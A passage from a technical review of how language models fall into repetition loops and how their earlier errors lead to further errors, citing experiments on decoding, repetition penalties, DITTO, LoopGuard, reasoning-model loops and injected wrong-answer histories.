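Heads that carry meanings or tasks could produce these effects. A function vector might represent "answer wrongly" or "agree with the user" just as it represents "name the capital". But Yin and Steinhardt tested tasks with correct answers, and Feucht and colleagues studied individual words and names. Halawi and colleagues provide closer evidence, since they found false induction heads that promote wrong answers. However, those heads work by copying labels already in the prompt.

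Yin and Steinhardt's method could test this idea directly. Researchers could record each head's average output over histories with many different wrong answers, insert that average while the model processes a history without wrong answers, and measure whether it makes more mistakes. Repeating the experiment with histories in which the model agrees with the user would show whether any heads carry a stance from one turn to the next.

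## Repetition loops

Attention heads that copy earlier text can keep a repetition loop going, often until the output reaches a length limit. Copying explains less well how a loop starts, or why some models loop far more than others. Researchers first studied these questions in GPT-2 and similar models, and returned to them in 2025 because loops had become common again in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

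### Loops in early models

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. They also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

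| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Nucleus sampling, top 95% | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |

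Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and looks for the most probable text overall. It loops less than greedy decoding on this measure, but largely because it writes shorter passages. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling and used here with p set to 0.95, because sampling from all tokens avoided loops but produced incoherent text.

The perplexities show that GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to looping text than to human writing, so a better search for probable text would not stop the loops. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that good writing is not the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that most phrases they tested, including random strings of words, become more probable with each repetition. They called this a positive feedback loop, and later research calls it *self-reinforcement*.

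### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback by pasting a sentence, such as "I love oranges.", into the context up to 100 times and recording the probability of each token at every repetition. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

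Their main measure is the average token probability after n copies. For a sentence of L tokens, x₁ to x_L, it is

TP(n) = (1/L) Σ P(xₗ | n copies of the sentence, then x₁ … xₗ₋₁).

TP(0) is the probability before any repetition. A second measure is the share of tokens that have become more probable than at their first occurrence. The third, the *winner rate*, is the share that have become more probable and are now the model's first choice. If every token in the sentence meets both conditions, greedy decoding will repeat the sentence.

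All three measures rose almost steadily with the number of copies and then levelled off. A single earlier copy made over 90% of the tokens more probable, even in the random strings. Each copy also lengthened the context, but length alone can't explain why a particular string of random words becomes likely.

The starting probability made a large difference. Real sentences, which started out fairly likely, gained probability faster than random strings and reached a higher ceiling within a few repetitions. Greedy decoding tends to produce sentences with high starting probabilities, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own greedy output. This fits Mahaut and Franzon's later finding that natural loops begin with high probabilities.

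### Repetition in the training data

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia text, so the model can't have learned to loop by imitating loops there. But people do repeat words and phrases, and *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) argues that this ordinary repetition is the underlying cause of looping.

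One study measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that are duplicates. It then sorted a training set by this measure, split it into six parts of equal size, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Their output was also much more repetitive than the text they were trained on. In the full Wikipedia set, duplicates made up 3.6% of the two-word sequences in human text and 47.1% of those in the model's greedy output.

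Sorting the data could also have separated subjects or styles, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on the full dataset. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, which made it harder to predict a word by finding its earlier occurrence. The share of duplicates in the output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of random words reduced it only to 38.3%.

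Hiding repetition made the model worse at predicting human text, raising its perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Earlier mentions help a model predict words tied to the subject of a text, such as a general's rank in an article about uniforms. Masking those mentions in an ordinary GPT-2 model clearly lowered the probability of the word when it came up again. Copying is therefore useful for predicting text, but it leads to loops when the model applies it to its own output.

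Li and colleagues' explanation is compatible with self-reinforcement, although they present the two as rivals and call self-reinforcement a by-product of training on repetitive text. Repetition in the training data explains how a model learns to copy, and self-reinforcement describes the effect of this copying once the model starts repeating itself. The experiment with hidden phrases supports both, since it left the data unchanged and interfered only with how the model learned to copy. It also fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that repetitive training samples speed up the formation of induction heads.

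This account helps explain why early chatbots looped less than GPT-2. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a standard instruction dataset with little repetition, and duplicates in its output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia raised the figure to 54.1%. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't reduce repetition by itself, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

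### What sampling, penalties and training change

Sampling changes only how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. It works best before a loop is well established. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, sampling will reproduce the whole sentence only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If self-reinforcement has raised each probability to 0.99, the chance is 82%, and at 0.999 it is 98%. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes a loop as locked when the chance of escaping at each repetition is close to zero, because the model will then probably use up its token budget before it escapes.

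Repetition penalties change token scores just before the program picks the next token. The simplest kind lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, including those that need to appear again. A more selective penalty called DRY ("don't repeat yourself") lowers a token's score only if the token would extend a repeat of an earlier sequence in the context. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeat, but the length count restarts at certain characters, called breakers, such as line breaks and quotation marks.

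This leaves a gap, which *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* demonstrates. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, the penalty can't exceed λb^(g−1−a), where λ, b and a are settings. With λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, for example, the limit is 4.3 when g is 6 and 13.1 when g is 8. Subtracting 4.3 from the score of a looping token with a probability of 99.9% lowers its probability to 93%, while subtracting 13.1 lowers it to 0.2%. In the experiments, locked loops persisted when g was 6 or less and almost disappeared when g was 8 or more.

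Structured text such as JSON is full of breakers, and loops are most common there. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of those to structured prompts. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its responses to prose prompts and 16% of those to structured ones. An extended version of DRY eliminated the loops that ran to the length limit in five models. But the original DRY lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 percentage points, since repeating an expression is often useful in a chain of thought.

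Training can change the probabilities themselves. *Unlikelihood training* penalises a model for giving a high probability to tokens that have already appeared. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the share of duplicate four-word sequences in greedy output from 44.2% to 28.3%, and a stronger version lowered it to 7.6%. But the models trained this way still showed self-reinforcement. When the researchers pasted in repeated sentences, the models gave them a higher probability with each copy.

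Their own method, DITTO, targets the climb directly. It trains the model on artificial texts in which one sentence repeats until the context is full. The loss for each token is

−log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|),

where Pₙ is the token's probability in the nth repetition and λ is usually 0.5. The loss is zero when each probability is half the previous one, so a token at 0.4 should fall to 0.2 and then 0.1. After this training, probabilities dropped rapidly as the copies accumulated. Duplicate four-word sequences fell only to 22.0%, far above the human rate of 1.1%, but human judges preferred DITTO's text to that of the stronger unlikelihood method 65% of the time. The model also became slightly better at predicting human text. Self-reinforcement is therefore a habit that training can reverse without removing the useful kind of copying.

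### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition loops reappeared in models that reason in chains of thought. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The threshold is strict because mathematical writing normally contains some repetition. When they lowered it to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, nearly all the additional cases they checked were harmless, such as the reuse of an algebraic expression.

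With greedy decoding, every model looped. The smallest version of OpenThinker3, with 1.5 billion weights, looped in 30% of its responses. It was trained by *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher". Its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also with 1.5 billion weights, looped most often, at 76%.

Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. The small OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Only the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it, and they reached that stage more often when the problem was easy.

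A student model that perfectly learned its teacher's behaviour would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in what the student learned. They propose two ways these errors could cause loops.

### A hard step next to an easy one

The first explanation starts from a point in a proof where the model can either take the right next step or restate something already established. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and restates 30% of the time. Greedy decoding from the teacher would always take the right step. But the right step depends on the problem, and the student may be unable to identify which of several steps this problem needs.

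Let there be five kinds of problem, equally common, each with its own right step. A student that can't distinguish them has to use the same probabilities for all five. Call these q₀ for restating and q₁ to q₅ for the five steps. Its average loss in training is

−0.3 log q₀ − (0.7/5)(log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅).

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when each one equals its coefficient. That gives 0.3 for restating and 0.14 for each of the five steps. Restating is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding takes it. The choice and its probabilities are then the same as before, so the model restates again.

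Pipis and colleagues prove this for any number of steps, n, and any probability, p, of the easy choice. The student gives each hard step a probability of (1 − p)/n. If p is 0.3, restating becomes the most likely choice once the student confuses three steps, because each hard step then has a probability of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The assumption that the student can't distinguish the steps at all is extreme, but partial confusion would shift the probabilities in the same direction.

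In the same calculation, at a temperature of 1, the student restates only 30% of the time and soon leaves the loop. But it still takes one of the four wrong steps 56% of the time, because a higher temperature changes how the program picks a step without teaching the model which step is right. OpenThinker3 largely stopped looping at higher temperatures, but it still wrote much longer answers than its teacher.

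To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer on walks through mazes. In each maze, a start point leads to a junction with five corridors, one of which ends at the goal. At every point, the training walks moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 and jumped back to the start with a probability of 0.3. Choosing the right corridor is hard to learn, while jumping back is easy. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with 20% for picking a corridor at random. The loops disappeared when the researchers shortened the corridors, which makes the right one easier to learn.

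Real chains of thought are harder to analyse, but one of them shows a similar pattern. While working on a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, the student, the small OpenThinker3, kept restating how to form a word. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's.

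### The same mistake again

Loops can also form when no step is hard. In a second version of the maze, the training walks chose a corridor at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The ideal model would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, perhaps 0.22 for one corridor and 0.19 for another, and the same corridor tended to get the highest probability each time the model returned to the start. With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept choosing that corridor. It visited it nearly 12 times on average and solved 44% of the mazes. At every positive temperature tested, it solved about 99%.

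Much of this persistence must come from a fixed bias in what the model learned, even though it looks like self-conditioning, where choosing a corridor once makes the model more likely to choose it again. Pipis and colleagues checked this by looking at the model's second choice, which greedy decoding never takes. Between consecutive visits, the top choice stayed the same 80% of the time and the second choice 60% of the time. Self-conditioning can't explain why a corridor that the model has never entered keeps its rank. The fixed bias is the same kind of shared cause as the different mixtures in Heckman's urns.

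These loops disappeared when the researchers made the training walks slightly less likely to re-enter a corridor. The model then solved every maze with greedy decoding and never entered the same corridor twice. Developers could apply the same idea to distillation by choosing teacher texts in which a failed attempt is followed by a different approach.

### Circling before repeating

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) present LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems meant to cause loops. Three of the seven kinds of problem are long calculations, such as working out a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps or conditions, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or riddles about who is telling the truth. The prompt includes an instruction to write out every step.

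They distinguished two kinds of loop. In a *numerical loop*, the model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens, although no problem requires more than 500 digits. In a *statement loop*, it repeats one or more sentences. Numerical loops occurred at similar rates in all kinds of model, while statement loops were mostly confined to reasoning models. Reasoning models learn from texts that often reconsider earlier steps and start over, so they have more ways to go back to an earlier point.

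At a temperature of 0.6, open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of LoopBench problems. Closed models looped less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, almost always in strings of digits. No model looped on more than 10% of the 2025 AIME problems, so the LoopBench figures describe unusually difficult conditions.

To see how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations for each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. Before the model repeated any sentence word for word, it was already cycling through the same few groups, rephrasing the same ideas. In one OpenThinker3 example, the model made a mistake about the digits of a number, ran into a contradiction, went back to check its work, and derived the same contradiction five more times in different words.

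When verbatim repetition began, the entropy of the next token abruptly dropped almost to zero, and the activations for a given word became nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Just before this, the text contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", and the model's attention to them was unusually high. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention triggers the loop. But a model stuck on a problem would also write "But" and "Wait" more often, so these words could be a symptom of the difficulty.

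Numerical loops seem to start more simply, when the correct output is itself repetitive, such as a repeating decimal in a long division or a long run of zeros in a calculation. The model repeats itself correctly at first and then fails to stop.

The early signs are strong enough for a rough warning system. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations and raised an alarm when its score stayed high for several sentences. In the main model they studied, the alarm caught 76% of statement loops before they began, about 49 sentences ahead on average, but it also went off on 28% of normal answers. Their test set had roughly equal numbers of loops and normal answers. If only one answer in 20 were heading for a loop, about seven in eight alarms would be false at these rates.

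### Do larger models loop less?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found less looping in the larger models of each family. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how often models resumed from a line of reasoning they had already found to be wrong during failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems. Larger models did this less, though it remained common with both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. Among older models, Li and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion weights and only slowly after that, with considerable repetition remaining at 66 billion.

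However, Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and model size, and infer that loops don't come from limited capacity. They and Pipis and colleagues tested some of the same models, and the separate figures for the two kinds of loop help explain the disagreement.

| Model | Loops on AIME, greedy decoding | Statement loops on LoopBench | Numerical loops on LoopBench |
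|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 45% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Not tested | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Not tested | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Not tested | 4% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 13% | 28% |

Statement loops became rarer with size in both families that have three models. In the Qwen3 family, numerical loops became more common with size, so the total did not improve. The contest problems require argument more than hundreds of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted probably resemble statement loops. Three models per family is weak evidence, but it suggests that larger models get stuck in an argument less often, but do not get stuck producing endless digits much less often.

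QwQ-32B and the largest distilled DeepSeek model have about the same number of weights, but their looping rates on the contest problems are 4% and 37%, respectively. How a model learned to reason therefore matters at least as much as its size. Duan and colleagues also applied a mild repetition penalty to all the open models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The penalty may be why Phi-4-reasoning, which tends to repeat a stock phrase, looped so much less in statements on LoopBench.

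### What sustains a loop

A repetition loop is an in-context consistency effect only if earlier repetitions make the next one more probable, but loops can occur without this. When the training walks included some exploration, the model in the first maze gave the jump back to the start a probability of about 0.3 at each visit to the junction, no matter how many times it had been there. Greedy decoding kept choosing the jump because it was always the most probable option. The model would have looped in the same way even if it couldn't read its earlier cycles.

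In two of OpenThinker3's looping answers, the top token's probability was unremarkable when the final loop began and then rose towards 1. Pipis and colleagues call this rise a catalyst because it makes a loop harder to leave, whatever started it.

Adding looping walks to the training data, one in every thousand, reproduced the rise in the maze. The probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on, as Bayes' rule predicts. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the junction and back with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, whereas a looping walk does so every time. Each cycle is therefore 4.8 times as likely in a looping walk. After five cycles, the probability that the walk is a looping one rises from 0.1% to 71%, and the probability of another jump back rises from 30% to about 80%. Web pages that repeat a line many times are rare, but language models have probably been trained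 on enough of them to learn the same pattern.

A stronger model can also fall into a loop that a weaker one began. In the problem about digits, Pipis and colleagues cut the student's text where it first reached a contradiction and had the teacher continue with greedy decoding. The teacher found the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts. When they cut the text later, after the student had begun repeating a list of sums, the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts. This is close to an injected history, since the teacher hadn't written any of the repetition. But it is a single problem, and the five attempts are nearly identical. When the teacher continued from the later cut at a temperature of 0.7, it escaped the loop in 34 of 50 attempts.

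Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of repetition loops to the model's attention pattern. When the model predicts a token, most of its attention goes to the beginning of the context and the most recent tokens. After a few cycles, the recent tokens are all repetition, so the model has little else to continue from. The measurements fit this explanation, but Duan and colleagues didn't test it by intervening on the attention.

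The best test so far is to remove the repeated text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that does this in the *key-value cache*, the stored keys and values that let a model attend to earlier tokens without processing them again. The tool monitors the last 256 tokens for a small vocabulary, text that compresses easily, and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older context, and some of the recent text outside the loop.

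They tested it on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. (Their prompt set is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.) When the task was to extract data into a strict format, both models looped every time without the tool, and 1.3% and 1.7% of the time with it. A second set of prompts instructed the model to keep correcting and expanding its own draft, and the tool reduced looping from about 94% to between 2% and 3%. Some repetition in that second task arguably followed the instructions, since the prompt called for an endless cycle.

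Deleting part of the cache seems to break loops because it removes the repetition, not because it shortens the context or disturbs the model in other ways. A common method that keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones didn't help, and pruning the cache constantly still left a loop rate of 80%. Another common method, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, produced the most repetitive text, because in a loop those are the repeated tokens.

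This is good evidence that repetition in the context sustains a loop, at least in very small models. Xu, Wu and colleagues also report that larger models take longer to start looping on these prompts, but they didn't test LoopGuard on larger models. A lower loop rate also doesn't show that the extracted data were correct. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per answer on average, usually between the 800th and 1,300th token. Either the first deletions failed to break the loop completely, or the models started repeating themselves again soon after each one.

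## Why errors lead to more errors

In a repetition loop, a model repeats the same text, but one error can also lead to different errors. For example, a model that looks up the wrong number in one answer might add two numbers wrongly in the next. This effect, in which a model's own earlier errors raise its error rate, is called self-conditioning. According to a well-known argument, long outputs must fail even without self-conditioning.

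### The argument that long outputs must fail

The argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, who presented it at a debate in March 2023. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

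The same formula applies to the steps of a task. If each step has accuracy p, the probability that a model completes t steps without an error is pᵗ. This probability falls to 50% when t = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to make the more hopeful point that small gains in accuracy on single steps can let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, for example, lets it complete tasks ten times as long. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in every 9,750 steps. Under the formula, the limit on output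 length depends on e, so it isn't fixed.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from an error. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and the slides for a later seminar state it explicitly (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). Miranda (2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet the assumptions, particularly when a program checks their output.

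The error rate is unlikely to be the same for every token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that grammar and the surrounding text make most tokens easy to predict. They cite an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% risk of error, the whole answer has a 0.004% chance of being correct. If only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others carry none, the chance is 40%. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with the number of difficult tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that number to grow more slowly than the length of the text, but they did not fit their model to data.

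An error rate can also rise during a task for reasons other than earlier errors. In Serval's ledger experiment, Qwen3-8B had to mark any code it had already seen. Its chance of a first mistake rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The model did not become worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. Many of the late errors involved codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and repeats that far apart came up mostly or only late in the run. In other late errors, the model marked new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

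*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, applies the constant-rate formula to whole tasks. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. Ord found that this roughly matched data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. He changed this view in 2026 because further analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

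*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't settle the question, because tasks differ in difficulty like the urns in Heckman's example. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%, the average success rates imply a failure rate of 5.5% per minute at the start and 2.2% after 20 minutes, although the rate never changes within any task. A failure rate that rises within each task would fit the data equally well.

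Zhao therefore gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. Both versions began with the same steps, but the models were less accurate on them when they had to complete twice as many steps in total. Mistakes in the extra steps can't explain this, because those steps came later. The longer version also had longer lists in its prompt, which seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

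When errors cluster because of a shared cause, the formula underestimates the share of transcripts with no errors. In the earlier example of transcripts from two models, one wrong 5% of the time and the other 40%, the average error rate is 22.5%, so the formula gives 8% as the share of ten-answer transcripts with no errors. The true figure is 30%, because most of the errors fall in the weaker model's transcripts.

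### Exposure bias

Researchers were concerned that a model's errors could lead to more errors before chatbots existed. A model is trained on text written by people, but when it generates text it continues from its own output. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and Arbuzov and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and others with formalising it. A translation program, for example, might choose a wrong word early in a sentence and produce a combination of words unlike any in its training text. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and a second mistake takes the sentence even further from that text.

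Self-conditioning could cause the same decline for a different reason. Exposure bias occurs when the text is unfamiliar and the model has learned too little to predict it well. In self-conditioning, the model may have learned from plenty of text containing mistakes, and it continues the mistakes as part of the pattern.

More suitable training could help with either problem. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* attributes the difficulty to the training data, not to writing one token at a time. One remedy it considers is a collection of language models' mistakes, each followed by a correction, but this would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for such a collection. The model writes its own answers during training and is rewarded for good ones, so it can learn to continue well after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues credit a 2015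 paper by Ranzato and others with proposing this as a treatment for exposure bias.

### Early evidence from chatbots and code

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early mistake makes a model produce false claims that it could otherwise recognise. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Most of the questions took several steps to work out, but both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

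Zhang and colleagues then asked the models about each false claim in a new chat. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. They call these claims *snowballed hallucinations*, because they apparently resulted from the models staying consistent with a wrong first word. Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

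A lack of knowledge can't explain most of these claims. But the experiment doesn't measure self-conditioning, because the second error follows logically from the first. Once a model has denied that a prime number is prime, any explanation it gives for that answer must be false. Checking a claim is also easier than writing an explanation. A more direct test would insert "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer and then measure errors on an unrelated question.

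Errors also cluster in code. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 100,000 Python functions from public projects and had models write the body of each one, using the preceding code as context. They then used a program to check both the context and the new function for errors without running the code. The table shows the results for a model with 2 billion weights.

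| Type of error | Rate when the context has the same error | Rate when it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 3.4% | 8 |
| Unused variable | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8 |
| Formatted string with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 0.1% | 216 |
| Name redefined before use | 2.4% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Undefined local variable | 7.0% | 0.06% | 109 |

These figures are only correlations, because the errors in the context were already in code people had written, and the researchers did not add or remove any to see what changed. The checking program may also misread some projects' unusual code as an error, both in the original and in a correct continuation. The largest ratios are for rare errors. Undefined names were the most common error, and only 26% of the functions with one followed a context that also had one, so most of these errors arose without an example to copy.

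A preregistered experiment posted on an internet forum tested for an "incorrectness cascade", in which wrong answers lead to more wrong answers until the model gives nothing else. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had to choose between two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)", after an injected history of up to ten questions with wrong answers. With most instructions, one or two wrong answers made little difference, but the error rate then rose fairly steadily, to about 70% after ten. When instructed to be as accurate as it had been before, the model passed a 90% error rate after only four wrong answers. Describing the model as superintelligent did not significantly change the effect. These results replace an earlier set that a programming bug had distorted.

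The experiment did not test matching histories of correct answers, but ten short questions are probably too little text for length alone to explain a rise to 70%. A larger problem is that the wrong answers followed a perfectly regular pattern, so GPT-3.5 may have learned "choose the wrong option" as a task, just as large models learn flipped labels. Errors in real use are usually mixed with right answers and seldom follow such a clear rule.

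### Adding errors to a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested mixed histories with their running-total task. They first let models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, work without interference and without reasoning before each answer. All but the two smallest got the first total right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To fail that often at a constant accuracy, it would have to get fewer than about 95.5% of steps right, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on.

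The models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total. The full task, which combines the lookup with the running total, was harder still.

When the researchers then injected errors, accuracy fell as the history grew longer and as the share of errors in it rose. Increasing model size reduced the first effect but not the second. After a correct history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. The same three became less accurate as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong totals is likely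 to continue with another wrong total. This fits the flipped-label experiments, in which large models followed misleading examples more closely than small ones did.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures of AI agents for cases in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. But these agents ran without injected errors, so the difficulty of the task could have caused both the earlier and later mistakes. In some cases, the agent repeated the same unsuccessful action, which could be a repetition loop.

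### Why reasoning helped

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. A model can ignore its earlier answers in this task because the user's messages still contain every word it needs to recalculate the total.

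Writing out the steps was not enough by itself, since Gemma3 models instructed to think step by step still self-conditioned when the history contained reasoning with errors. Deleting the earlier reasoning made models without this reinforcement learning stop reasoning altogether, despite the instruction. They copied the short answers that remained in the history, which is another in-context consistency effect.

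The experiments therefore don't separate the two explanations. A further experiment could leave the earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, in the history of a model trained by reinforcement learning. If the model still did not self-condition, the training would be the more likely explanation. The result also comes from only one family of models.

### Removing errors and checking for them

If errors in the context cause more errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma3-12B's context to its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. Some of this gain may come from the shorter context rather than the missing errors. The method also suits their task unusually well because the task requires only the latest total from the history, whereas later answers in ordinary conversations often depend on earlier ones.

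Asking models to check their work was less successful. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its last total and recalculate the full sum if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks took up so much of the context that accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

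Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn also helped only slightly. Arbuzov and colleagues expect voting to work well when the attempts make different mistakes. The small gain suggests that the attempts here often made the same mistakes, perhaps because they all had the same history.

When an AI agent acts on files or databases, a corrected history can be misleading, because deleting a mistake from the text doesn't undo its effects. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, then had another model take over. That model got 50% of the next few entries right with the unedited history, but only 44% when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value. It got 66% right with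 a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length.

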